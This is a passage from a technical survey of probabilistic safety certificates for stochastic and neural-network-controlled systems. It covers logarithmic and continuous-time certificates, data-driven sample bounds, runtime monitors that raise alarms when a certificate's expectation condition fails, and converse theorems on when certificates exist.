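The uncorrected bounds also cover only a very short horizon. For the cart with a coarser division into regions, the growth constant c is 0.625 and the safety probability is 0.375. Under the formula 1 − (γ + cN), these values fit only N = 1, since the bound would be negative at N = 2. The corrections lower c to about 10⁻⁶ in all the rows where they were needed. A bound of 0.951 then falls by only 0.01 over another 10,000 steps, so the corrected systems have useful guarantees over long horizons.

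Mazouz and colleagues choose the corrections by steering the average next state towards the point where B is smallest. They justify this by claiming that a sum of squares is convex, which is false because (x² − 1)² has two separate minima. The bounds don't depend on this claim, because the algorithm recomputes the growth after each correction.

Only Žikelić and colleagues combined a neural policy with a neural certificate. Both networks had two hidden layers of 128 units, and all three tasks had two state variables and bounded noise. They ran the loop with several values of ρ, each with a limit of three hours, and reported the highest that succeeded. These were infinite-horizon reach-avoid probabilities of 93.3% for a linear system with limited inputs, 92.1% for an inverted pendulum, and 90.4% for steering between two obstacles. As a baseline, they trained certificates by Lechner and colleagues'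 method, which ignores the unsafe set, and then calculated what these certificates proved about avoiding it. The baseline gave 83.4% and 47.9% on the first two tasks and no certificate on the third.

In the linear system, the best policy succeeds with probability 1, so the 93.3% isn't evidence of a difficult task. Runs start at most 0.05 outside the target, and the unsafe set begins more than 1.1 away. A constant input of −0.2 for starting states on the right, or +0.2 for those on the left, moves every starting state into the target in one step, whatever the noise.

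### Logarithmic certificates

The grid argument takes more computation when the required probability ρ is close to 1. Between the initial set and the unsafe set, C must rise from at most 1 to at least 1/(1 − ρ). If the two sets are a distance of 1 apart, L_C is at least 9 for ρ = 0.9, at least 99 for ρ = 0.99, and at least 999,999 for ρ = 0.999999. At an initial state outside the target, C is at most 1 and cannot become negative, so it can decrease by at most 1. The margin τK must be smaller than this decrease, so τ must be below one millionth when ρ = 0.999999.

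Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, train the logarithm of the certificate instead. Their network V = ln C must satisfy

- V(x) ≤ 0 on the initial set;
- V(x) ≥ ln(1/(1 − ρ)) on the unsafe set;
- ln E[exp(V(x(t+1))) | x(t) = x] ≤ V(x) − ε for every x outside the target where V is below the unsafe level.

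For ρ = 0.999999, V has to climb by only 13.8 instead of 999,999. The grid argument carries over because a small change in V multiplies exp(V) by a factor close to 1, which also limits the change in the average. The verifier therefore needs only a relative margin, which suits a function whose values span six orders of magnitude. If C falls by 10% on average at a starting state where it equals 1, and C and V are each as flat as their conditions allow, τ must be below 10⁻⁷ with the original conditions and below about 0.0076 with the logarithmic ones. The logarithmic grid is therefore 76,000 times coarser in each dimension.

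After taking the logarithm, it isn't enough for V to fall on average, because by Jensen's inequality the logarithm of the average of exponentials of V is at least as large as the average of V. Badings and colleagues found that the smaller climb outweighs this drawback. In the running example, the certificate with the best bound, exp(8(x² − 1)), is the exponential of a much gentler function.

They also tightened the Lipschitz bounds of the networks by weighting each unit by how much it affects the output. Suppose the first layer copies its input to two units, and the output is the first unit plus a tenth of the second. Multiplying the layers' unweighted bounds gives 2 × 1 = 2. If the verifier counts the second unit a tenth as much when it measures distances, the product is 1.1 × 1 = 1.1, which is the network's true Lipschitz constant.

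Finally, Badings and colleagues refine the grid only at points where this can help. If the expected value of C at a grid point is not lower than C, the candidate is wrong there and a finer grid will not help. If it is lower, but by less than the margin, a smaller cell may be enough. They report that these changes let them consistently verify infinite-horizon reach-avoid probabilities of up to 99.9999%.

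### Continuous time

All these certificates are for discrete-time systems. When engineers approximate a continuous-time system by discrete steps, the proof covers only the approximation, which can behave differently. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina, 2025) gives the example dX = −½X dt + dW. Over one unit of time, the true average state falls to 61% of its starting value, but a single step of the usual approximation halves it.

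Neustroev and colleagues' certificates replace the expected next value with the generator, the average rate of change that Prajna and colleagues had used. The generator contains second derivatives of the certificate, which a ReLU network lacks at its corners, so Neustroev and colleagues use smooth units. They derive formulas for the derivatives and propagate intervals through those as well. The intervals for the generator are much looser than those for the certificate, so many cells fail at first. The verifier halves each failed cell along each of its d dimensions, producing 2ᵈ smaller cells, and tries again up to a fixed depth.

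The method was tested on two systems, each with two state variables: an inverted pendulum with a neural policy, and a pair of quantities with noise proportional to their size. For the pendulum, training needed about 3 runs of the verifier, which took about 15 seconds each on average. For the other system, it needed about 11 runs, averaging about 21 seconds each.

The certificates are also meant to prove that the system stays in the target forever after reaching it. This requires V to fall on average inside the target, except in a small core where V is at most α, and to be at least β at the target's edge. The claimed probability of staying is then 1 − α/β. But α/β only limits the risk that a run which has just left the core reaches the edge before it returns, and the run faces this risk every time the noise pushes it out of the core. The theory assumes that the noise vanishes at the resting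 point, but the noise on the pendulum has constant strength. The pendulum will therefore eventually leave any bounded target with probability 1. The reach-avoid bound is not affected, because it covers the run only until it reaches the target.

### Conditions that hold by construction

Some conditions can be built into the network instead of trained. Žikelić and colleagues pass the output through the function ln(1 + eᶻ), which is always positive, so C can't be negative. The initial and unsafe conditions can be met by scaling. If C is at most a on the initial set and at least b on the unsafe set, dividing it by a gives a valid certificate with ρ = 1 − a/b, provided that C decreases in expectation wherever it is below b. Neustroev and colleagues compute their reach-avoid probability from the trained network in this way. The expected decrease remains the difficult condition.

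Reinforcement learning also offers a starting point for this condition, because many of its algorithms train a value function alongside the policy. The value function is a network that estimates the total future reward or penalty from each state. Suppose a run receives a penalty of 1 if it enters the unsafe set, and a small penalty δ for every step before it reaches the target or the unsafe set. The expected total penalty D(x) then falls by exactly δ per step on average, is zero in the target, and is at least 1 on the unsafe set. If D is at most 1 − ρ on the initial set, D/(1 − ρ) meets all the reach-avoid conditions. Every policy that succeeds with probability above ρ from every initial state therefore has a certificate of this kind, as long as the average length of its runs is bounded and δ is small enough. However, Žikelić and colleagues require C to be continuous, and D may jump at the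 edge of the target.

In practice, value functions usually discount the future. If a failure after t steps costs λᵗ, for some λ below 1, the value function W satisfies

E[W(x(t+1)) | x(t) = x] = W(x)/λ

at every safe state, so W grows on average. The process λᵗW(x(t)) is still a martingale, and Ville's inequality bounds the probability of failing within N steps by W(x(0))/λᴺ. For λ = 0.99 and N = 100, this finite-horizon bound is about 2.7 times W(x(0)).

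A trained value function only approximates W, with errors in both directions. Because the exact condition is an equality, even small errors violate it. An engineer can allow for some error by proving the inequality for a smaller λ. Lowering λ from 0.99 to 0.98 lets the average grow by about one percentage point more per step and raises the factor for 100 steps from 2.7 to 7.5.

### Size, run time and timeouts

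The largest system in these experiments is Mazouz and colleagues' two-link pendulum, with six state variables and a layer of 512 units, but its certificate is a polynomial. The neural certificates of Mathiesen and colleagues cover up to three state variables with three hidden layers of 128 units. When the policy was also a neural network, Žikelić and colleagues and Neustroev and colleagues used systems with only two state variables. The longest run, for the wheeled robot with four state variables, took almost seven hours. Each additional state variable multiplies the number of cells, so a faster computer raises these limits only slightly.

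The loop can run out of time for several reasons. The policy may succeed with a probability below ρ, so that no certificate exists. A certificate may exist that training hasn't found. Or the candidate may already be valid, but the grid is too coarse to prove it.

A counterexample from the verifier isn't enough to distinguish these cases, because it is a state where the candidate certificate fails a check, not a run in which the policy fails. Evidence against the policy has to come from elsewhere, such as simulated runs that enter the unsafe set.

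Žikelić and colleagues' repair experiment shows how hard a timeout is to interpret. They stopped the first round of policy training after 20 iterations instead of 100 and tried to certify the resulting policies. With the policies fixed, the loop timed out on all three tasks. Those policies may have been unsafe or just hard to certify. When the loop could also change the policies, it certified 96.7% for the linear system and 80.9% for the task with obstacles, but timed out again on the pendulum. The same method had certified 92.1% for the pendulum from a better starting policy, so the task itself did not cause the timeout. The 96.7% for the linear system is higher than the 93.3% from the main experiment, so the main experiment's timeouts at higher values of ρ for that system were failures of the search.

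Neustroev and colleagues' algorithm returns "No" instead of "Unknown" when it runs out of training rounds. This "No" means the same as "Unknown", because the algorithm has not shown that the policy falls short of the required probability.

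## Certificates when the noise or the dynamics are unknown, 2021 to 2026

The verifiers for neural certificates need the system's exact equations and exact noise distribution. Engineers often lack one or both. They may know how a drone responds to a force but have only recordings of the wind, or they may have a simulator they can run but not inspect. They then have to estimate the expectation condition from data.

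### Sample averages with a margin

Suppose an engineer knows the dynamics f but not the noise distribution, and has recorded M independent noise values w₁, …, w_M. The average over the record can replace the expectation in the c-martingale condition:

(1/M)[B(f(x, w₁)) + … + B(f(x, w_M))] + τ ≤ B(x) + c for every safe x.

The margin τ allows for error in the sample average, so the original condition holds if the true average exceeds the sample average by at most τ. With this margin, the solver has to raise c by about τ, which lowers the finite-horizon bound 1 − (γ + cN) by about Nτ.

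*Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates* (Salamati, Lavaei, Soudjani and Zamani, 2024) addresses the harder case of unknown dynamics, where an engineer can only start the system at chosen states and record where it goes. Repeated starts from one state give a sample average there, and a finite set of states gives finitely many inequalities. Lipschitz constants extend these inequalities to the states in between, as in the grid argument for neural certificates. Wu and colleagues point out that the engineer must know in advance the Lipschitz constants of both the dynamics and the certificate.

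They also question the use of Chebyshev's inequality in this work. For a single function whose values have variance σ², the inequality limits the probability that the average over M samples is wrong by τ or more to σ²/(Mτ²). But the solver chooses B after seeing the sample, and it favours functions whose sample average happens to be too low. Suppose a template contained 100 invalid certificates, each with an independent 5% chance of looking valid on a random sample. On 99.4% of samples, at least one would look valid, and the solver might pick it.

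In their finite-horizon work, Wu and colleagues use Rademacher complexity instead, which measures how well the functions in a template can fit random noise. It limits the error for all these functions at once, including the one the solver picks. For stochastic systems with known dynamics and bounded noise, they state that

M ≥ (U²/τ²)(2R + √(2 ln(1/δ)))²

samples are enough for confidence 1 − δ. U limits the length of the vector of coefficients, and R the length of the vector of monomials at the next state. One of their experiments uses degree-four polynomials on the unit disc, with U = 8, τ = 0.01 and δ = 0.001. R is then at least √5, so the formula requires at least 43 million samples. Even this is too few, because the proof assumes that B is at most U in size, when the correct limit is UR. Correcting this multiplies the square root by R and raises the requirement to at least 105 million.

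The confidence also applies to only one state at a time. For any state chosen in advance, at most 0.1% of sample sets are misleading, but the misleading sets can differ from state to state. A run visits many states, so Wu and colleagues claim only a one-step safety bound from this theorem.

For polynomial systems, a different argument can cover all states at once. Take the running example x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + 0.1w(t), but suppose the engineer knows only that the noise never exceeds 3 in size. For B = x², the expected next value is

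0.81x² + 0.18x·E[w] + 0.01·E[w²],

so the data only have to determine two numbers, whatever the state. If 100,000 samples have an average of 0 and an average square of 1, Hoeffding's inequality shows with 95% confidence that the true mean is within 0.028 of zero and the true mean square is at most 1.039. The expected growth is then at most c = 0.0104 at every state, and the 20-step safety probability is at least 0.75. With known normal noise the bound was 0.76.

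Wu and colleagues note a similar shortcut for piecewise linear systems, where only the mean of the noise matters. Their experiments all use polynomial systems, so the moment argument could turn their one-step bounds into finite-horizon ones.

In their results for a two-variable system with a degree-eight certificate, the growth constant was 0.0007 when the solver was given the noise distribution and 0.0107 when it was given only samples. The difference is exactly the margin of 0.01. The margin hardly affects the bound over one step, but over 100 steps it would reduce the bound to zero on its own.

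### From every noise value to a finite sample

The scenario approach avoids averages. It starts from a robust program, which requires a condition to hold for every possible noise value, and keeps only the constraints for M sampled values. Wu and colleagues search for a function h that is at most zero outside the safe set and satisfies

h(f(x, w)) ≥ γh(x) for every safe x and every sampled w,

where γ is now a fixed factor between 0 and 1. A state with h > 0 then moves to another state with h > 0, unless a new noise value breaks the inequality.

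A finite sample can limit how often this happens because only a few constraints determine the solution. Suppose the task is to find the smallest number at least as large as every noise value. The scenario solution is the largest of the M samples. A new value exceeds it only if that value is the largest of all M + 1, which happens with probability at most 1/(M + 1). In a convex program with m unknowns, at most m constraints determine the solution, so the average probability of a violation is at most m/(M + 1).

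Wu and colleagues' sample-size formula, M ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + m), adds a stated confidence to this argument and grows linearly with the number of template coefficients. For a degree-four polynomial in two variables, m = 15. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001 the requirement is

M ≥ 200 × (6.908 + 15) ≈ 4,382.

The 99.9% confidence covers all states at once, because the theorem limits the probability that a new noise value breaks the inequality at even one state. From every state with h > 0, the system therefore stays safe for k steps with probability at least 0.99ᵏ, which is 0.951 for five steps and 0.366 for 100.

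Wu and colleagues also give a theorem based on the VC dimension, which measures how many patterns of violations the functions in a template can produce. The theorem doesn't need the template to be linear in its coefficients, but it requires more samples and covers only one state at a time.

The count m = 15 omits the coefficients of the multiplier that the sum-of-squares (SOS) program adds to prove the inequality at all safe states. In Wu and colleagues' program, all samples share one multiplier, so its coefficients are additional unknowns in the sampled constraints and belong in m. The dynamics in this experiment are cubic, so h(f(x, w)) has degree 12. A multiplier of degree 10 gives a term of that degree and has 66 coefficients, which raises the requirement to 17,582 samples. If Wu and colleagues counted only the template, as their theorem does, their experiments used too few samples for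 the stated confidence.

A separate test needs fewer samples than any of these theorems. Once h is fixed, the engineer can draw fresh noise values and check for each one that the inequality holds at all safe states. If a new value had more than a 1% chance of violating the inequality at some safe state, the probability of passing 688 checks would be below 0.1%. The number of checks doesn't depend on the template, which may even be a neural network, but h has to pass all of them. *Safety verification of stochastic systems* (Salamati and Zamani, 2022) applied a related method, repetitive scenario design, to barrier certificates. This method alternates between solving on a smaller sample and testing the solution on a fresh one.

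| Method (ε = 0.01, δ = 0.001) | Samples | The confidence covers |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario theorem, 15 template coefficients | 4,382 | all states at once |
| Scenario theorem, template and multiplier | 17,582 | all states at once |
| VC dimension, 15 template coefficients | 66,352 | one state at a time |
| Test of a fixed h on fresh samples | 688 | all states at once |

In this experiment, a robust SOS search that knew the range of the noise certified 45% of the safe set in 4 seconds. The scenario method with ε = 0.01 certified 65% in 463 seconds. The robust search gives a stronger guarantee, because no noise value in the allowed range can ever push the system out of the certified region. For a predator-prey model, the robust search certified nothing, while the scenario method with ε = 0.1 and degree six certified 73% of the safe set.

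Both methods failed on a model of a jet engine. Its noise is uniform between −1.5 and 1.5, so large values are common, and the scenario program has to satisfy the inequality for all of them. The scenario program found no certified region even for ε = 0.99. The program with sample averages still gave one-step bounds, because an average weights large disturbances by how often they occur.

### An infinite horizon from finitely many samples

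A bound of (1 − ε)ᵏ falls to zero as the horizon grows. In their infinite-horizon work, Wu and colleagues therefore use samples only for the first part of a run. An SOS program first computes a robust invariant set from the known dynamics and noise range, without using samples. Once in this set, the system cannot leave it under any allowed noise value. The scenario approach then bounds the probability that a run reaches this set without first leaving the safe set.

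For the second step they look for a function h that is at most zero outside the safe set and grows by a factor γ > 1 at every step until the run reaches the invariant set. Let H be an upper limit on h outside the invariant set, and let a run start where h is at least β. If the inequality holds at every step, the run has to reach the invariant set within

K = ⌊log_γ(H/β)⌋ + 1

steps, because h can't grow beyond H. Each step fails with probability at most ε, so the infinite-horizon safety probability is at least (1 − ε)ᴷ. The confidence 1 − δ again covers all states in the certified region at once.

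They also solve the problem with the multipliers. A separate set of samples determines the multipliers of the sampled constraints, and the main program may only scale them all by one common factor. This factor is one more unknown, so the sample size is calculated with m + 1 in place of m. The other multipliers remain free, but they don't affect the sample size because they appear only in constraints without noise.

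The first example is a two-variable system on the unit disc with ε = 0.03. The largest robust invariant set covers 10% of the disc, and the method extended the certified region to 87% in about three minutes. From the point (0.45, 0), the infinite-horizon safety probability is at least 0.94. The finite-horizon scenario bound from the same point is below 0.05 for 100 steps.

The table shows the share of the safe set that the method certified with 99.9% confidence in three of the nine benchmarks, averaged over three repetitions. The safety probabilities are for an infinite horizon.

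| System | Robust invariant set | Safety at least 0.8 | Safety at least 0.5 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example, 2 variables | 10% | 43% | 74% | 247 seconds |
| Predator-prey model, 2 variables | 67% | 89% | 92% | 621 seconds |
| Benchmark with 6 variables | 6.5% | 19% | 73% | 519 seconds |

The invariant set doesn't have to be the largest possible. In a separate test on the predator-prey model, Wu and colleagues replaced an invariant set covering 66% of the safe set with one covering 12%, and the largest certified region shrank only from 94% to 89%. However, some runs may need more steps to reach the smaller set.

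The infinite-horizon claim depends heavily on the assumed range of the noise. Samples can show that the range is too small, but not that it is large enough. If the noise exceeds that range even once in a million steps, the system may leave the invariant set, and the proof doesn't limit how often this happens over an infinite run.

### Checking a certificate while the system runs

A certificate can also fail after deployment, for example because a motor wears out. Two papers from October 2026 describe monitors that watch a single run of a stochastic system and raise an alarm when the data contradict the expectation condition. They are *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* by Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues and *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* by Cao, Wu and colleagues.

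One increase in B proves nothing, because the condition only concerns averages. Repeating an ordinary statistical test after every step doesn't work either, because the chances of a false alarm add up. Both monitors use an anytime-valid test, which limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm. It works like the gambler's game behind Ville's inequality:

1. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1.
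2. Before each step it chooses a stake λ ≥ 0 from what it has observed so far.
3. After the step it multiplies its wealth by 1 + λ(B(x(t+1)) − B(x(t))). If the certificate allows growth of c per step, it subtracts c from the change in B.
4. It raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05.

B can't fall below zero, so a stake of at most 1/B(x(t)) keeps the wealth nonnegative. If the condition holds, no choice of stakes can make the wealth grow on average, so by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The test doesn't require a model of the dynamics.

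Giacobbe and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that at each step either moves 0.01 towards its target or slips back 0.01. The certificate is the distance to the target, on the assumption that the robot slips a quarter of the time. After rescaling, a forward step multiplies the wealth by 1 − λ/4 and a slip multiplies it by 1 + 3λ/4, where λ is the stake. The alarm is raised when the wealth reaches 20. If the robot starts to slip half the time, this takes about 22 steps with a stake of 1. If it slips 30% of the time, it takes about 470 steps with the best stake, which is about 0.27. In general, a violation that is five times smaller takes roughly 25 times as long to detect.

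### What an alarm proves

An alarm is evidence that the average growth of B exceeded the allowed amount at some state the run had visited. Giacobbe and colleagues prove that the probability of an alarm before any such violation is at most α. The alarm doesn't show where the violation occurred or that the system is in danger.

In one experiment, Cao and colleagues added a random push to a system from step 100 onwards, which made its certificate invalid. The monitor raised an alarm in 47% of a million runs of 400 steps, but none of these runs left the safe set. The alarms stopped after they retrained the certificate.

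The monitor of Cao and colleagues resets its wealth at the start of each run, so the limit α on the probability of a false alarm applies to each run separately. With α = 0.05, the probability of at least one false alarm in 20 independent runs can be as high as 64%. Dividing α by the number of runs keeps this probability at or below 5%, but the monitor then needs more evidence in each run to raise an alarm.

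Cao and colleagues tested a valid certificate by simulating 1,000 runs from each of 1,000 starting states. With α = 0.05, the highest false-alarm rate from any starting state was 0.9%, which is consistent with the theory.

They also tried a simpler monitor that always bets 1/B(x(t)). Its wealth is B(x(t))/B(x(0)), so it raises an alarm when B reaches 20 times its starting value. If B starts at 0.1, the alarm comes only when B reaches 2, although the system may already be unsafe at B = 1. After the random push, the simple monitor's alarm rate exceeded 5% for only 18% of the starting states, compared with 82% for the monitor that adapts its stakes to recent changes in B.

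### How quickly the monitors detect violations

Giacobbe and colleagues compared ways of choosing the stake from past scores. A monitor can weight all past observations equally, favour recent ones, or favour those from states near the current one. The table gives the number of runs, out of 50, in which each monitor detected the violation. Where a monitor raised an alarm in at least half the runs, the table also gives the median delay, measured in observations.

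| Change to the system | Steps in violation | Equal weights | Recent observations | Nearby states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building, 8% heating loss | 25% | 0 | 0 | 50 (3,043) |
| Building, 12% heating loss | 38% | 0 | 0 | 50 (732) |
| Tanks, burst probability 0.35 | 5.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tanks, burst probability 0.45 | 11% | 0 | 0 | 34 (28,507) |
| Linear system, feedback 5% weaker | 100% | 19 | 12 | 16 |
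| Linear system, feedback 20% weaker | 100% | 50 (2,241) | 50 (1,349) | 50 (2,264) |

In the building, the condition fails only in some regions and still holds on average over the whole run, so pooling all observations gives a monitor no reason to bet. If the monitor instead gives more weight to nearby states, it learns where the condition fails and bets when the run returns there.

They also changed the dynamics of systems whose neural policies and certificates had been trained with Badings and colleagues' method. The monitor that favours nearby states raised an alarm in 43% of runs, compared with 11% for each of the other monitors. The experiment doesn't establish in how many runs the condition failed, so these figures aren't detection rates.

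### What silence leaves unproved

A run without an alarm doesn't show that the certificate is valid. The monitor has no data on states that the run never visited, and it can miss small violations for a long time. When the linear system's feedback was 5% weaker, the condition failed at every step, but each version of the monitor raised no alarm in more than half the runs.

A run can also be unsafe while the monitor raises no alarm. Even a valid certificate allows some runs to fail, and Cao and colleagues note that such a run can approach the unsafe set without producing evidence against the certificate.

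Some failures also happen too fast for the monitor to prevent. Cao and colleagues tested their monitor on a robot arm controlled by π0.5, a neural network that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. They introduced six faults, such as rotating the movement commands or pushing the hand, and counted a run as unsafe if the arm left a box-shaped workspace. Without intervention, 83 of 180 runs were unsafe. When an alarm stopped the arm and locked its joints, the number fell to 19.

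This result used a threshold that starts low and rises during the run, which favours early alarms but raises the limit on false alarms from 10% to 27% per run. With the constant threshold and its 10% limit, 40 runs were unsafe. Many of the exits the monitor missed happened within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had accumulated.

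## How close certified bounds come to the true probability, 2024 to 2026

A certified bound can be far from the true safety probability even when the engineer knows the dynamics and the noise exactly. The search may have missed a better certificate, the template may not contain one, or the conditions that every certificate must satisfy may rule one out. Telling these cases apart requires knowing the true probability and the best bound that any certificate could prove.

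### The exact probability

Chen and colleagues compare certificates with dynamic programming, which computes a finite-horizon safety probability exactly by working backwards one step at a time. Let F_k(x) again be the probability that a run from x fails within k steps. F_k is 1 at every unsafe state, F_0 is 0 at every safe state, and for every safe x

F_k(x) = E[F_{k−1}(f(x, w))].

A run from a safe state fails within k steps exactly when it takes one step and then fails within the remaining k − 1. After N rounds of this recursion, 1 − F_N(x) is the exact probability that a run from x stays safe for N steps.

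In the running example, x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + 0.1w(t) with unsafe set |x| ≥ 1, the first round gives the probability of reaching the unsafe set in one step, which is 7% from x = 0.95. Later rounds have no simple formula, so a computer has to store each F_k on a grid. With 100 grid points per variable, a system with one state variable needs 100 numbers per round, and a system with six needs a trillion.

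In the running example, if runs continue after leaving the safe set, x(t) is normally distributed and the probability that |x(t)| ≥ 1 is easy to calculate for each step. From the worst starting point, 0.2, these probabilities add up to 0.00014 over 20 steps. The true failure probability is lower, because the sum counts a run once for every step it spends outside the safe set. The certificates x² and x⁴ gave upper bounds on the failure probability of 0.24 and 0.042, about 1,700 and 300 times the sum.

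### A certificate as a relaxed solution

Mazouz and colleagues had proved by induction that F_k is at most B + kc. Chen and colleagues read this result as a statement about the recursion. If B + kc takes the place of F_k, the c-martingale condition turns the equality into an inequality:

B(x) + kc ≥ E[B(f(x, w)) + (k − 1)c] for every safe x.

The functions B, B + c, B + 2c and so on are therefore a relaxed solution of the recursion.

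The certificate keeps one shape for all rounds, while the exact solution can change shape in every round. The certificate also rises by the same constant at every state and has to come from the template. Each of these restrictions can loosen the bound.

### Where the running example loses accuracy

The finite-horizon bound adds the largest average growth of B at every step, wherever the run is. One can measure how much this loosens the bound by following each run until it enters the unsafe set or completes 20 steps, then averaging B over the final states. This average is also an upper limit on the failure probability, since every failed run contributes at least 1, but it uses the actual growth of B instead of the maximum.

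| B(x) | Certified limit on failure | Average of B at the end |
|---|---|---|
| x² | 0.24 | 0.053 |
| x⁴ | 0.042 | 0.0084 |
| x⁸ | 0.021 | 0.0010 |

Assuming the worst growth at every step therefore makes the bound about 5 times larger for x² and x⁴, and about 20 times larger for x⁸. The rest of the gap, down to 0.00014, comes from the shape of B. For example, a run that ends at 0.25 is safe, but it still counts as 0.06 in the average of x².

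Using one function with one constant is not the main problem here. Let m(x) be the average number of steps before a run from x enters the unsafe set, and define

B(x) = 1 − m(x)/m(0).

This function is nonnegative because runs from zero last longest on average, and it equals 1 on the unsafe set, where m is zero. Each step shortens the average remaining time by exactly one step, so B grows on average by 1/m(0) at every safe state, and its worst-case growth equals its typical growth. A rough calculation gives an m(0) of about 120,000 steps and an upper bound of about 0.0002 on the probability of failure within 20 steps, close to the sum of 0.00014.

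So the template causes most of the loss. The ideal function is nearly flat through most of the safe set, rises steeply near the edge, and jumps to 1 at |x| = 1. Powers of x can't match this shape, and their growth varies from state to state, so using a single constant c for all states loosens the bound. But an engineer can't just use the ideal function, because computing m is about as hard as computing the safety probability.

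### Certified and exact values in published tests

Chen and colleagues tested certificates on a system for which they could compute the exact answer,

x(t+1) = (−0.5 + w(t))x(t),

where w is uniform between −1 and 1. Runs start at −0.9 and have to stay between −1 and 1 for 50 steps. The true failure probability is 0.2321, and the best certificate of degree 6 gave a limit of 0.5891.

A better solver would hardly have improved the bound. The expected value of the function 0.49x⁴ + 0.51x⁶ never increases in the safe set, which gives an upper bound of 0.593 on the failure probability, even for an infinite horizon. The true failure probability is about 0.3 just inside the edge of the safe set and 1 just outside it. A polynomial has to be close to 1 on both sides of the edge, so its bound is loose at the starting state, which is near the edge.

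The template matters as much for reaching a target. From the same start, the probability of safely reaching |x| ≤ 0.6 within 50 steps is 0.7708. Chen and colleagues proved lower bounds of 0.2027 with degree 2, 0.4136 with degree 8, and 0.6080 with degree 14. An earlier condition by Bai Xue, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, gave 0.1591 with degree 2 and 0.5732 with degree 14.

They also removed a source of slack on the unsafe set. Their certificates use a growth factor as well as a constant:

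E[B(f(x, w))] ≤ B(x)/α + β for every safe x.

For the induction to hold, the upper bound on the failure probability must still be at least 1 at unsafe states after k rounds. Earlier conditions ensured this by restricting α and β. Chen and colleagues noticed that the bound at each unsafe state either only rises or only falls from round to round, so checking the first and last rounds is enough.

With α = 1.01, the new condition lowered the upper bound on the probability of failure from 0.7428 to 0.5915. But the best bound over all tested values of α fell only from 0.5903 to 0.5891, so the new condition mainly makes the bound less sensitive to the choice of α.

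Their second test is the running example without its policy, x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.1w(t), starting from |x| ≤ 0.1 with a horizon of 20 steps. The new condition did not help. The limit was 0.21 at α = 1, which can be proved by hand using x², and 0.19 at α = 0.96. They did not compute the true probability, but Lévy's inequality, a standard result on symmetric random walks, shows it is below 0.06.

For larger systems, a second certificate can show how loose the first one is. *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (2025) reviews conditions that prove an upper bound on the safety probability. In the simplest case, a function v is at most 1 everywhere and grows by at least β > 0 on average at every safe state. Runs that stay safe for N steps each contribute βN to the total expected growth, and the average of v cannot exceed 1, so

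P(the run stays safe for N steps) ≤ (1 − v(x(0)))/(βN).

If a certificate proves that the true probability is at least 0.6 and such a function proves that it is at most 0.65, a larger template can raise the certified bound by at most 0.05.

### When a certificate must exist

A converse theorem starts from the safety of the system and proves that a certificate exists. Xue (2024), in *Sufficient and Necessary Barrier-like Conditions for Safety and Reach-avoid Verification*, proved one for infinite-horizon safety of discrete-time stochastic systems. Let V(x) be the probability that a run from x ever leaves the safe set. V is 1 outside the safe set, and inside it

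V(x) = E[V(f(x, w))].

V is therefore a standard barrier certificate if every state outside the safe set counts as unsafe. A certificate that proves a safety probability of at least 1 − γ exists exactly when the true probability is at least 1 − γ from every initial state. The theorem doesn't require continuous dynamics, and it covers systems that only just reach 1 − γ. Xue proved a similar result for the stopped process that Prajna and colleagues studied.

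For the running example V is 1 everywhere, so this certificate proves nothing useful.

Reach-avoid guarantees are harder, because a run may stay in the safe set forever without reaching the target. The exact recursion can then have several solutions, some of which overstate the probability of success. Xue avoids this by discounting. A run that reaches the target safely after τ steps counts as λ^τ, for some λ below 1, and one that never does counts as zero. The discounted recursion has only one bounded solution, but that solution is below the true probability. With λ = 0.99, a run that is certain to arrive after 100 steps counts as only 0.37. Proving a probability of 0.9 for it requires a λ of at least 0.99895.

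The converse theorem therefore applies only when the true probability is strictly higher than the required one. For any single start, some λ below 1 is then close enough to 1, but across a whole initial set, different starts might need values of λ ever closer to 1. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) still listed this as an open problem.

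In *Converse Barrier Certificates for Set-Based Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification*, Xue and Ong (2026) prove that one λ works for the whole initial set if that set is closed and bounded, the dynamics are continuous, and the safe and target sets are open. Under these conditions, a run that succeeds under a given sequence of noise values also succeeds from nearby starting states. A small change in the starting state can therefore raise the discounted value suddenly but can't lower it suddenly. The proof relies on this property, called lower semicontinuity.

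Their certificate may still have jumps, which polynomials can't approximate closely everywhere. Xue published three further theorems that provide smoother certificates:

- Xue (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Continuous Barrier-like Conditions for Discrete-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification*, assumes that the noise spreads the next state out, so that very small regions have a very small probability from every state. Averaging over such noise smooths out the jumps.
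- Xue (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-like Conditions for Continuous-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification*, treats stochastic differential equations.
- Xue (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification*, covers safety up to a fixed time, with a certificate that may depend on time as well as the state.

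All the results in the table are for stochastic systems.

| Source | Guarantee | Main assumptions | Certificate | Strict margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xue (2024) | Safety, discrete time, infinite horizon | None on continuity | Any function | Not needed |
| Xue and Ong | Reach-avoid, discrete time, infinite horizon | Continuous dynamics, open safe and target sets | May jump | Needed |
| Xue (2026) | Reach-avoid, discrete time, infinite horizon | The same, plus bounded sets and noise that spreads out | Continuous or polynomial | Needed |
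| Xue (2026) | Reach-avoid, continuous time, infinite horizon | Noise in every direction, smooth set boundaries | Polynomial | Needed |
| Xue (2026) | Safety, continuous time, finite horizon | Noise in every direction, smooth set boundaries | Polynomial in state and time | Needed |

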